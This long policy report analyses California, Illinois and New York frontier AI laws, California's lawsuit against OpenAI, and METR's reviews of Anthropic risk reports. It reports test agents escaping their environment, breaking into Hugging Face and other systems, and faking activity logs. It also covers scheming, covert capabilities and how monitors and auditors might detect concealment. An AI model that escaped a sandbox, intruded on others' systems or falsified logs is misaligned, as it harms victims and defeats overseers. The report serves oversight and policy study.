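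The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and the break-in is not publicly known to have caused any of these. The fourth doesn't require harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

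This wording does not clearly exclude the evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED concludes that it does. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI itself. The independent report by METR and Redwood Research, which appeared after the hearing, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and the state could argue that this was deception outside the purpose of the test. The state would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the Office of Emergency Services has given no sign that it reads the act this way. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

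OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but has since asked for a stronger law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that the company wants the act to require tighter cybersecurity, as well as monitoring for serious incidents during model training and evaluation. Those changes would close much of the gap. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. Legislators could shield start-ups by applying SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold to the new duties.

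### The investigation and the complaint

Several states began questioning OpenAI soon after the break-in became public. A group of attorneys general wrote to the company on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California had opened a formal investigation by early September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

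Before the lawsuit, Bonta's office spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's plans to restructure. In October 2025 he announced concessions from OpenAI, including a commitment to prioritise safety (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The lawsuit names both the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company.

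California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company removed safeguards for its experiments while assuring the public that it ran them under strict control. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. No court has tested these allegations.

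The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into foreign government databases containing health information, and into databases of code on which many applications depend. It says that in another attack they gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta says the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

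Only a few of those incidents are publicly known. The complaint's opening does not define a loss of control, and 80 brief escapes from a test environment would be less alarming than 80 break-ins. The state would need a description of each incident to judge its severity, but according to Bonta, OpenAI refused to provide these descriptions. It allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

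The complaint alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in July that its own security team had found the activity. If OpenAI gave the state and the public different accounts, that could support the claim that it misled people about how well it monitored its models.

Based on its earlier statements, OpenAI may defend itself by pointing to its disclosure, the outside review and its tighter controls, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It may also argue that such tests only work with the safeguards off. Bonta would answer that a company that deliberately removes safeguards must take more care over its test environment.

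The lawsuit may help the state obtain the evidence that its subpoenas did not. Once a case is in court, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a party to comply. Outside a lawsuit, an attorney general who receives an incomplete reply to a subpoena usually has to ask a judge to enforce it. The European Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer, though it cannot question staff in person.

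### Why the suit relies on general laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are a polluting factory and a blocked road.

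Bonta could still rely on SB 53 without naming it in the caption, by presenting a breach of it as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. A breach of almost any other statute can count as such a practice, and SB 53 by its terms does not limit remedies under existing law. Bonta alleges, for example, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework OpenAI published in May, breaking them in July would violate SB 53.

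SB 53 would probably be a poor basis for the whole case. The state's own officials had said that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. The act also provides only a civil penalty for breaking a framework and does not mention an injunction. The general laws let Bonta challenge how OpenAI conducts its tests, whether or not the company made a promise about them.

They also leave more to argue about. To win on nuisance, the state has to connect OpenAI's testing to a harm to the public. OpenAI can reply that its agents injured particular organisations, each of which can seek its own remedy, and that it has fixed the flaws. Bonta argues in the complaint that the danger continues and that the next escape could affect anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. A judge's view of this may depend on what the 80 incidents turn out to be.

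For the deception claim, the state can compare specific statements with OpenAI's records. The claim resembles the false-statement rule in SB 53 and seems the more straightforward of the two, but it concerns what OpenAI told people about its tests, so a company that said nothing about its tests would be less exposed to such a claim.

### Private lawsuits

Hugging Face cannot collect the penalty in SB 53, because only the attorney general can sue for it. But it could sue OpenAI under other laws, for example for negligence. A private claimant that lost money or property can also use the Unfair Competition Law to seek an injunction or get its money back, though not civil penalties.

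A claim under the federal law against hacking would be more difficult. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state would probably have violated that law if it had carried out the same intrusion deliberately, but OpenAI can answer that it never intended its models to leave the test. Victims may also have reasons not to sue. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and an organisation that suffered little measurable loss would spend more on lawyers than it could recover. If OpenAI never told some of the affected organisations about the intrusion, they may not know they have a claim.

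### What a court could order

The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million in SB 53. The complaint also asks for an injunction and for abatement, an order to remove the nuisance. The "other equitable relief" in its title could include an order to give up profits from the unlawful conduct. The table applies these remedies to the invented firm, which gained 200 million (here in dollars) by skipping its tests.

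| Remedy | What it would take to cancel the gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalty, at most $1 million each | 200 violations, if the firm is certain to pay | One careless release may produce only a few violations |
| Unfair Competition Law penalty, at most $2,500 each | 80,000 violations, if the firm is certain to pay | The total depends on what the court counts |
| Surrender of profits | An order covering the full 200 million | The court must work out which profits came from the breach |
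| Injunction or abatement | An order early enough to stop the conduct before it pays | Someone has to check that the firm obeys |

If the firm had a one-in-eight chance of having to pay, it would take 1,600 violations for SB 53's penalties to deter it. Even with the $10 million penalty in the earlier version of the bill, it would have taken 160. The act's penalty therefore mainly serves to establish publicly that a company broke its word, and the company may lose customers or investors as a result.

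The smaller penalty could produce the larger total, depending on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of OpenAI's 80 admitted losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If it instead counted each customer who received a misleading statement, the maximum for one million customers would be $2.5 billion. Judges have discretion over the amount and would be unlikely to impose anything close to that, but the possibility gives the state some leverage in a settlement.

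Making a firm give up its unlawful profits deters it only if it is sure to be caught. If the hypothetical firm had an even chance of escaping, it would keep 100 million on average. A court would have to add a penalty of more than 200 million on top of the forfeited profits to make the breach unprofitable on average. In OpenAI's case, it would also be hard to say how much the company earned from testing its models carelessly, since the prototype that carried out most of the attack was never for sale.

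An injunction avoids these calculations. A judge could order OpenAI to seal its test environments, monitor the agents in real time and stop a test at the first sign of an escape, and could punish the company for contempt if it disobeyed. A temporary order could come long before the trial. A delay of a few months to its next model would probably cost a developer racing its rivals more than any penalty in SB 53. The judge would have to word the order carefully, because a ban on testing dangerous abilities would leave OpenAI knowing less about the models it sells.

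A court would have difficulty checking compliance because it has no staff able to examine a test environment. A judge could appoint an outside monitor and require OpenAI to give that person access. OpenAI would then face the kind of independent scrutiny that legislators removed from SB 53, while every other developer in California could continue without it.

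## Illinois and New York: yearly outside audits and a supervisory office

Laws that closely follow California's SB 53 take effect in Illinois and New York in January 2027, and each state adds a measure that California lacks. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York has created an office to supervise developers, who pay for it.

### Who supported the Illinois law

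An earlier Illinois House bill, *HB4705*, combined audits of large developers with child-safety rules for chatbots. SB 315, the bill that became law, passed the legislature on 29 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). The votes were 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites Broadband Breakfast. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. He complained that Congress had not passed a similar law because many of its members were "captive to special interests" (Daily Herald). Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats).

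OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Five senators voted against it. The endorsements and votes applied to the whole bill, so they don't show what the companies or senators thought of the audit clause. Resistance to audits was clearer in California, where legislators removed them from SB 53 while the technology industry was lobbying to weaken the bill.

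The White House objects to state AI laws in general. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, quotes an official who warned of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". California, New York and Illinois have mostly avoided that so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model with the same core definitions and thresholds. A developer that already complies in California has less to do to comply in the other two states, which may help explain why the companies didn't fight the Illinois bill.

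### Which developers need an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's thresholds of more than 10^26 operations for a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue for a large frontier developer. Only large frontier developers need an audit.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and to have an audit begin a year later. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. During 2027, large developers must already register with the state, and every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act defines these incidents as California does, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face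 break-in either.

Illinois protects more whistleblowers than SB 53 does. It shields the staff who manage catastrophic risks, and the legislature also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith, such as an engineer who maintains a test network. It is less clear whether Illinois employment law would protect an engineer who works in San Francisco.

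### What the auditor does

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count. It also sets no waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor. In other industries, economists have tested whether auditors who depend on their clients this way tell the truth.

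The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. A ban on notes would make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later. The act does not mention access to the model or interviews with staff, though an auditor could argue that it cannot do the work without them.

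The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given the responsible senior staff real authority;
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed, the people who took part and their conflicts of interest.

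The lead auditor must sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that a personal signature improves the results.

The audit does not directly cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, because these are in other sections of the act. An auditor who found that a developer had hidden an incident could still report this as a breach of the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

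Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward.

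If officials ask for the report, the developer can still give them a redacted version, so in effect it decides first which parts of a critical audit the attorney general can read. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, developers give the AI Office unredacted reports in most cases. The Illinois act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some full reports by other means, such as a subpoena.

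### A weak framework can pass

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which mainly requires it to write a framework and follow it. If the invented firm promises one week of tests for biological risks before each release and does so, the auditor should find that it complied, even if experts think a month is the minimum. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each of them.

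Audits could weaken frameworks by giving developers another reason to avoid precise promises. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing but acknowledge that it only works if there are meaningful standards to audit against.

Even so, the design has advantages over SB 53. An auditor could quickly establish, for example, whether OpenAI ever assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project says are missing. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and can recommend improvements where it finds deviations. A developer that ignored a published recommendation would find it awkward to explain why after an accident.

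Brundage and colleagues add that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. They also argue that an auditor with several clients can spot weak practices by comparing them and spread better ones. These arguments are plausible, but they rest mostly on experience in other industries, where auditors usually have more detailed standards to apply.

### What a violation costs

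The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can sue. The grounds for suing are the same as in SB 53, plus failing to have an audit. The attorney general could use a bad audit report as evidence of a violation, but the report is not itself a violation. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

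A developer that skips its first audit risks a penalty of at most $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate a thorough audit would cost. The fine alone would therefore give it little reason to comply. But the developer would almost certainly be caught, because anyone can see that it has not published a report. The fine for a second missed audit could be $3 million.

For other violations, the audit mainly raises p, the chance that a firm has to pay. In the earlier example, p was 12.5 percent because each of three steps had an even chance of success. If an audit raised the chance of obtaining the evidence to nine in ten, p would rise to 22.5 percent. The average cost of a violation would then rise from $375,000 to $675,000 with a penalty of $3 million, and from 75 million to 135 million with the EU's maximum fine of 600 million for the hypothetical firm. Neither sum would outweigh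 a gain of 200 million, but the audit would add far more deterrence in the EU, which doesn't require one.

### New York's supervisory office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amendment reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to the AI Law Wiki.

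The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds as the laws in California and Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the required frameworks as identical to California's. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, a difference in wording that could make a vague framework more likely to break the law there than in Illinois. New York does not require an audit.

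The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The state has named the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. The statement names the company's main owners and the people who will answer the office's questions. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

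The office charges large developers for its running costs. The act requires each company to pay a "pro rata" share but does not specify how to divide the costs. The companies cannot reduce their payments when the office makes a decision they dislike, so they have less influence over it than a client has over an auditor. Illinois funds its agency's work the same way, but the EU's AI Office has to compete for money from the general budget.

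DIGIT can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to register or to correct false information in its statement. That is $365,000 for a full year, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The office cannot fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and the act gives it no right to enter a laboratory or test a model.

The office's more important power is to write rules. It can make developers report or publish more than the act requires, for example by sending in their frameworks or giving more information after an incident. It might require reports of escapes during tests, which SB 53 doesn't seem to cover. A developer could argue in court that such a rule goes beyond the act. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report and recommend any changes to the law.

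The office has had little time to prepare. Spangler reports that its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director in September 2026. Registration opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### A specialist office or an attorney general

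New York's attorney general, Letitia James, brings the lawsuits against developers that break their frameworks, mislead the public or fail to report an incident. In November 2026 she announced a dedicated unit for AI safety laws and began hiring for it. The state also has a specialist office that gathers information, while the attorney general seeks the larger penalties.

An office that reads every developer's reports each quarter can notice when a developer starts leaving things out. It can also build knowledge between incidents and adjust its demands without waiting for the legislature. An attorney general usually gets involved after something has gone wrong and must divide staff between AI and many other subjects. But an attorney general can take a company to court and can use general laws as well as the AI act, as California's has done with OpenAI.

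Splitting the work creates a risk that evidence won't reach the office that needs it. DIGIT must "consider" sending incident reports to the attorney general, but it can decide not to. In Illinois, developers report incidents to the agency and the attorney general at the same time. Sharing reports between states is also a problem because they are confidential. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

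| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
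| Changes to the rules | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions | DIGIT can add reporting duties | The agency recommends changes from 2029 |

### What counts as a proper audit

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to detailed rules the profession has developed over decades. AI has no comparable rules. Brundage and colleagues found no widely accepted criteria detailed enough to audit a frontier developer, and the Illinois act does not require any official to write them.

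Under their own definition of a frontier AI audit, the auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The standards can include the law, industry practice and the developer's own policies, so an auditor following this definition could criticise a framework that the Illinois act would accept.

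The paper also calls for auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. For example, a developer may protect its customer interface well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the public safeguards. A model that is safe in a chat window may also become dangerous when the developer connects it to tools and lets it work alone for hours. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an internal test, and an audit of ChatGPT alone would have missed this.

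### Four levels of assurance

Auditors need to tell readers how much to rely on a conclusion. Financial auditors do this by distinguishing "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and those for AAL-2 to AAL-4 assume further investment.

| Level | Length | Access to models | Access to the company | Feasible |
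|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, word probabilities, and the option to switch off safety filters | Written statements, an organisation chart, some internal information and key staff | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some internal information, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use | Safety documents, records of decisions, past incidents and interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
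| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Any system, process, decision or relevant employee | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all activity, and checks on the hardware itself | Several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. It can find obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, and dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it would probably miss a difference between the documents and what staff do. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

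An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. It could catch a company that ran ten versions of a test and reported only the best three. It still assumes that the parts it samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run.

Auditors at AAL-3 can examine anything they choose and follow major decisions as the company makes them. They should detect most attempts at concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. According to the paper, someone other than the developer must pay for audits at this level, and an oversight body must receive the unredacted reports. The Illinois act does not meet either condition.

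AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company will cheat if it can. The auditors would test samples of the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to staff who reveal hidden computing power. The paper compares this to checking compliance with an arms control treaty and suggests it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Even at AAL-4, a completely new method of evasion could succeed.

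Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They define the frontier by what models can do, including any model less than a year behind the best, whereas the state laws define it by the number of computing operations. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and so could benefit from a demand for audits. Their recommendations therefore call for some caution, although they are frank about what the lower levels cannot detect.

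The Illinois act does not specify a level. The detailed assessment of internal controls it requires resembles the organisational part of AAL-2, but the act doesn't require the auditor to repeat any tests. An auditor could apparently meet its requirements by reading documents for a few weeks. The audit report must explain the auditor's methods, so readers should be able to tell a light audit from a thorough one unless the developer redacts too much of the explanation.

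### Standards and people

At the end of 2025, most outside assessments were one-off and done under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. Some companies did not name their evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has since begun to standardise the terms with AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, their pay cannot depend on their findings, and they must be free to choose their methods. These rules help make evaluators independent, but they don't specify how much testing is enough.

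Financial auditing has a body for such questions, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It sets standards, inspects auditors' work and can punish bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the government giving final approval to its standards, and a programme to accredit auditors. Some proposed federal laws would go further and license auditors. Without such a body, the first few audits in Illinois will largely define what is "generally accepted". If the attorney general thinks an audit was too superficial to count, a judge may have to decide whether it does, with little to compare it to.

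The shortage of people will be harder to fix. An audit team needs experts in testing models, computer security and corporate governance, and often in a specialised field such as biological weapons. Few people have the technical skills, and many of them own shares in AI companies because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. The Illinois ban on financial interests applies to the auditing firm, and it is unclear whether it also covers shares owned by individual staff.

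A specialist firm would also struggle to avoid depending on a few clients. In other fields, rules treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audited only five AI developers, for equal fees, would receive 20 percent from each. It could lower that share by taking on other work, or its specialists could subcontract to a large accounting firm with hundreds of clients. The Illinois act permits such subcontracting and sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer.

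Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the Illinois act makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified outsider, so from 2028 a developer without an auditor breaks the law. If there are too few good auditors by then, developers will have a strong incentive to argue that a less experienced firm has "demonstrated competence".

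## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Since October 2025, the nonprofit evaluation group METR has reviewed several of them. No law required these reviews, and Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028. In October and November 2026, METR published its views on the latest report. It agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had not shown this adequately.

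### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the situation on 15 July and covers misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, including one called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic counts a model's computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. A model that schemes while giving a harmless answer therefore counts, but one that makes an honest mistake does not. The company divides misalignment into three kinds:

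- known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists;
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs;
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in conditions so narrow that tests could miss it.

For each kind, let q be the probability that it exists, H the catastrophic harm to expect if it does, and u the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The risk from that kind is

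q × H × u,

and the total risk is the sum over the three kinds.

Anthropic supports its estimate with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, because in tests they were poor at reasoning without writing out the steps and at disguising their actions. Anthropic also considers pervasive misalignment very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests. It is less confident about context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic expects that a model attempting something catastrophic would have to reason about the plan often enough for monitoring to catch it.

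One of the remaining claims is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. It lists eight, such as a model undermining safety research or corrupting the training data of its successors. Together, the claims imply that the risk is "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" to allow for uncertainty.

The claims depend on one another, and Anthropic acknowledges that several would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Suppose a company estimates q at 2 percent and u at 25 percent. If its model is better at hiding its reasoning than the company thought, tests are more likely to have missed a problem and monitors are less likely to stop it. With q at 10 percent and u at 75 percent, the risk is 15 times as high for the same H.

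The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities. A model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise a test and hide them. On monitoring, thezvi points out that Anthropic did not notice its own models breaking into real companies until it searched its records in July. Thezvi still finds most of the conclusions plausible for current models, and praises Anthropic for disclosing much that it could have kept private.

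### What METR saw and who controlled the text

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". METR went much deeper in November and published two documents. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) checks Anthropic's claims, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's own estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

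Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a continuing arrangement a few days before the October review appeared. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The table compares these terms with those of the OpenAI investigation described earlier.

| Work | What the reviewers could use | What the developer could remove |
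|---|---|---|
| October review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| November review and assessment | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that this had happened |
| Continuing arrangement announced on 15 October | Internal tools and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
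| Investigation of OpenAI's July break-in | Six days at OpenAI's offices, without queries to the main model | Any non-public information |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review. METR made small changes after the company commented but did not change its conclusions. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its estimate, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

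Under the continuing arrangement, Anthropic cannot block publication. It can redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The November documents describe a much broader right to redact, so METR seems to have produced them under different terms.

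### Who pays METR

METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its reviews, but it discloses on its website that it accepts access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of a model. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that tokens worth millions of dollars make METR financially dependent. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million through a programme of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme.

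METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR's staff of about 35 far too small to watch a company with thousands of employees, and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published the reviews. The reviews are some evidence against the charge that METR cannot criticise Anthropic, because they called the company's evidence inadequate, which a reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. But nobody knows what a reviewer without these ties would have found. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw access also remains.

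Anthropic has a more direct financial relationship with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic believes the money should come from government or a shared fund. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

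### The October findings on misalignment

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic's first claim also concerns limited capabilities, but most of the others concern how the models behave and whether safeguards would work. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, it could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's safety work gets no worse.

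The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. To see why this matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before it is assessed, and that the assessment would rate 95 percent of safe models and 70 percent of dangerous ones as low-risk. A "low" rating would then reduce the chance of danger only to about 7.6 percent.

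The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to conclude that the company's monitoring, one of the safeguards on which its argument depends, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without the review, readers of the public report would have had too much confidence in that monitoring. They still cannot judge the examples themselves, but they know that outside reviewers have read them and found them worrying.

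### The November findings on AI research

Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a large enough acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. It also found that the August report had understated the acceleration.

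METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. It was cautious about the details because much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

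Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers is one public sign of the trend. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent.

The November findings mean that the reassurance from October can be relied on for less time. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, faster progress will use up that safety margin sooner: at double the pace, a margin that would have lasted a year would last six months. METR also published its reviews of the report 14 and 16 weeks after the date it covered, so a risk could grow considerably before outsiders published their assessment of it.

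### What the outsider added

METR had already found mistakes in an earlier report. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of how people in the company used the model. In its May review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and imprecise questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

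Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer sees anything. In August, while collecting records of its hacking tests for METR, Anthropic found some that its July search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these records revealed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The earliest case the company had previously disclosed was from April. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found no other incidents as serious.

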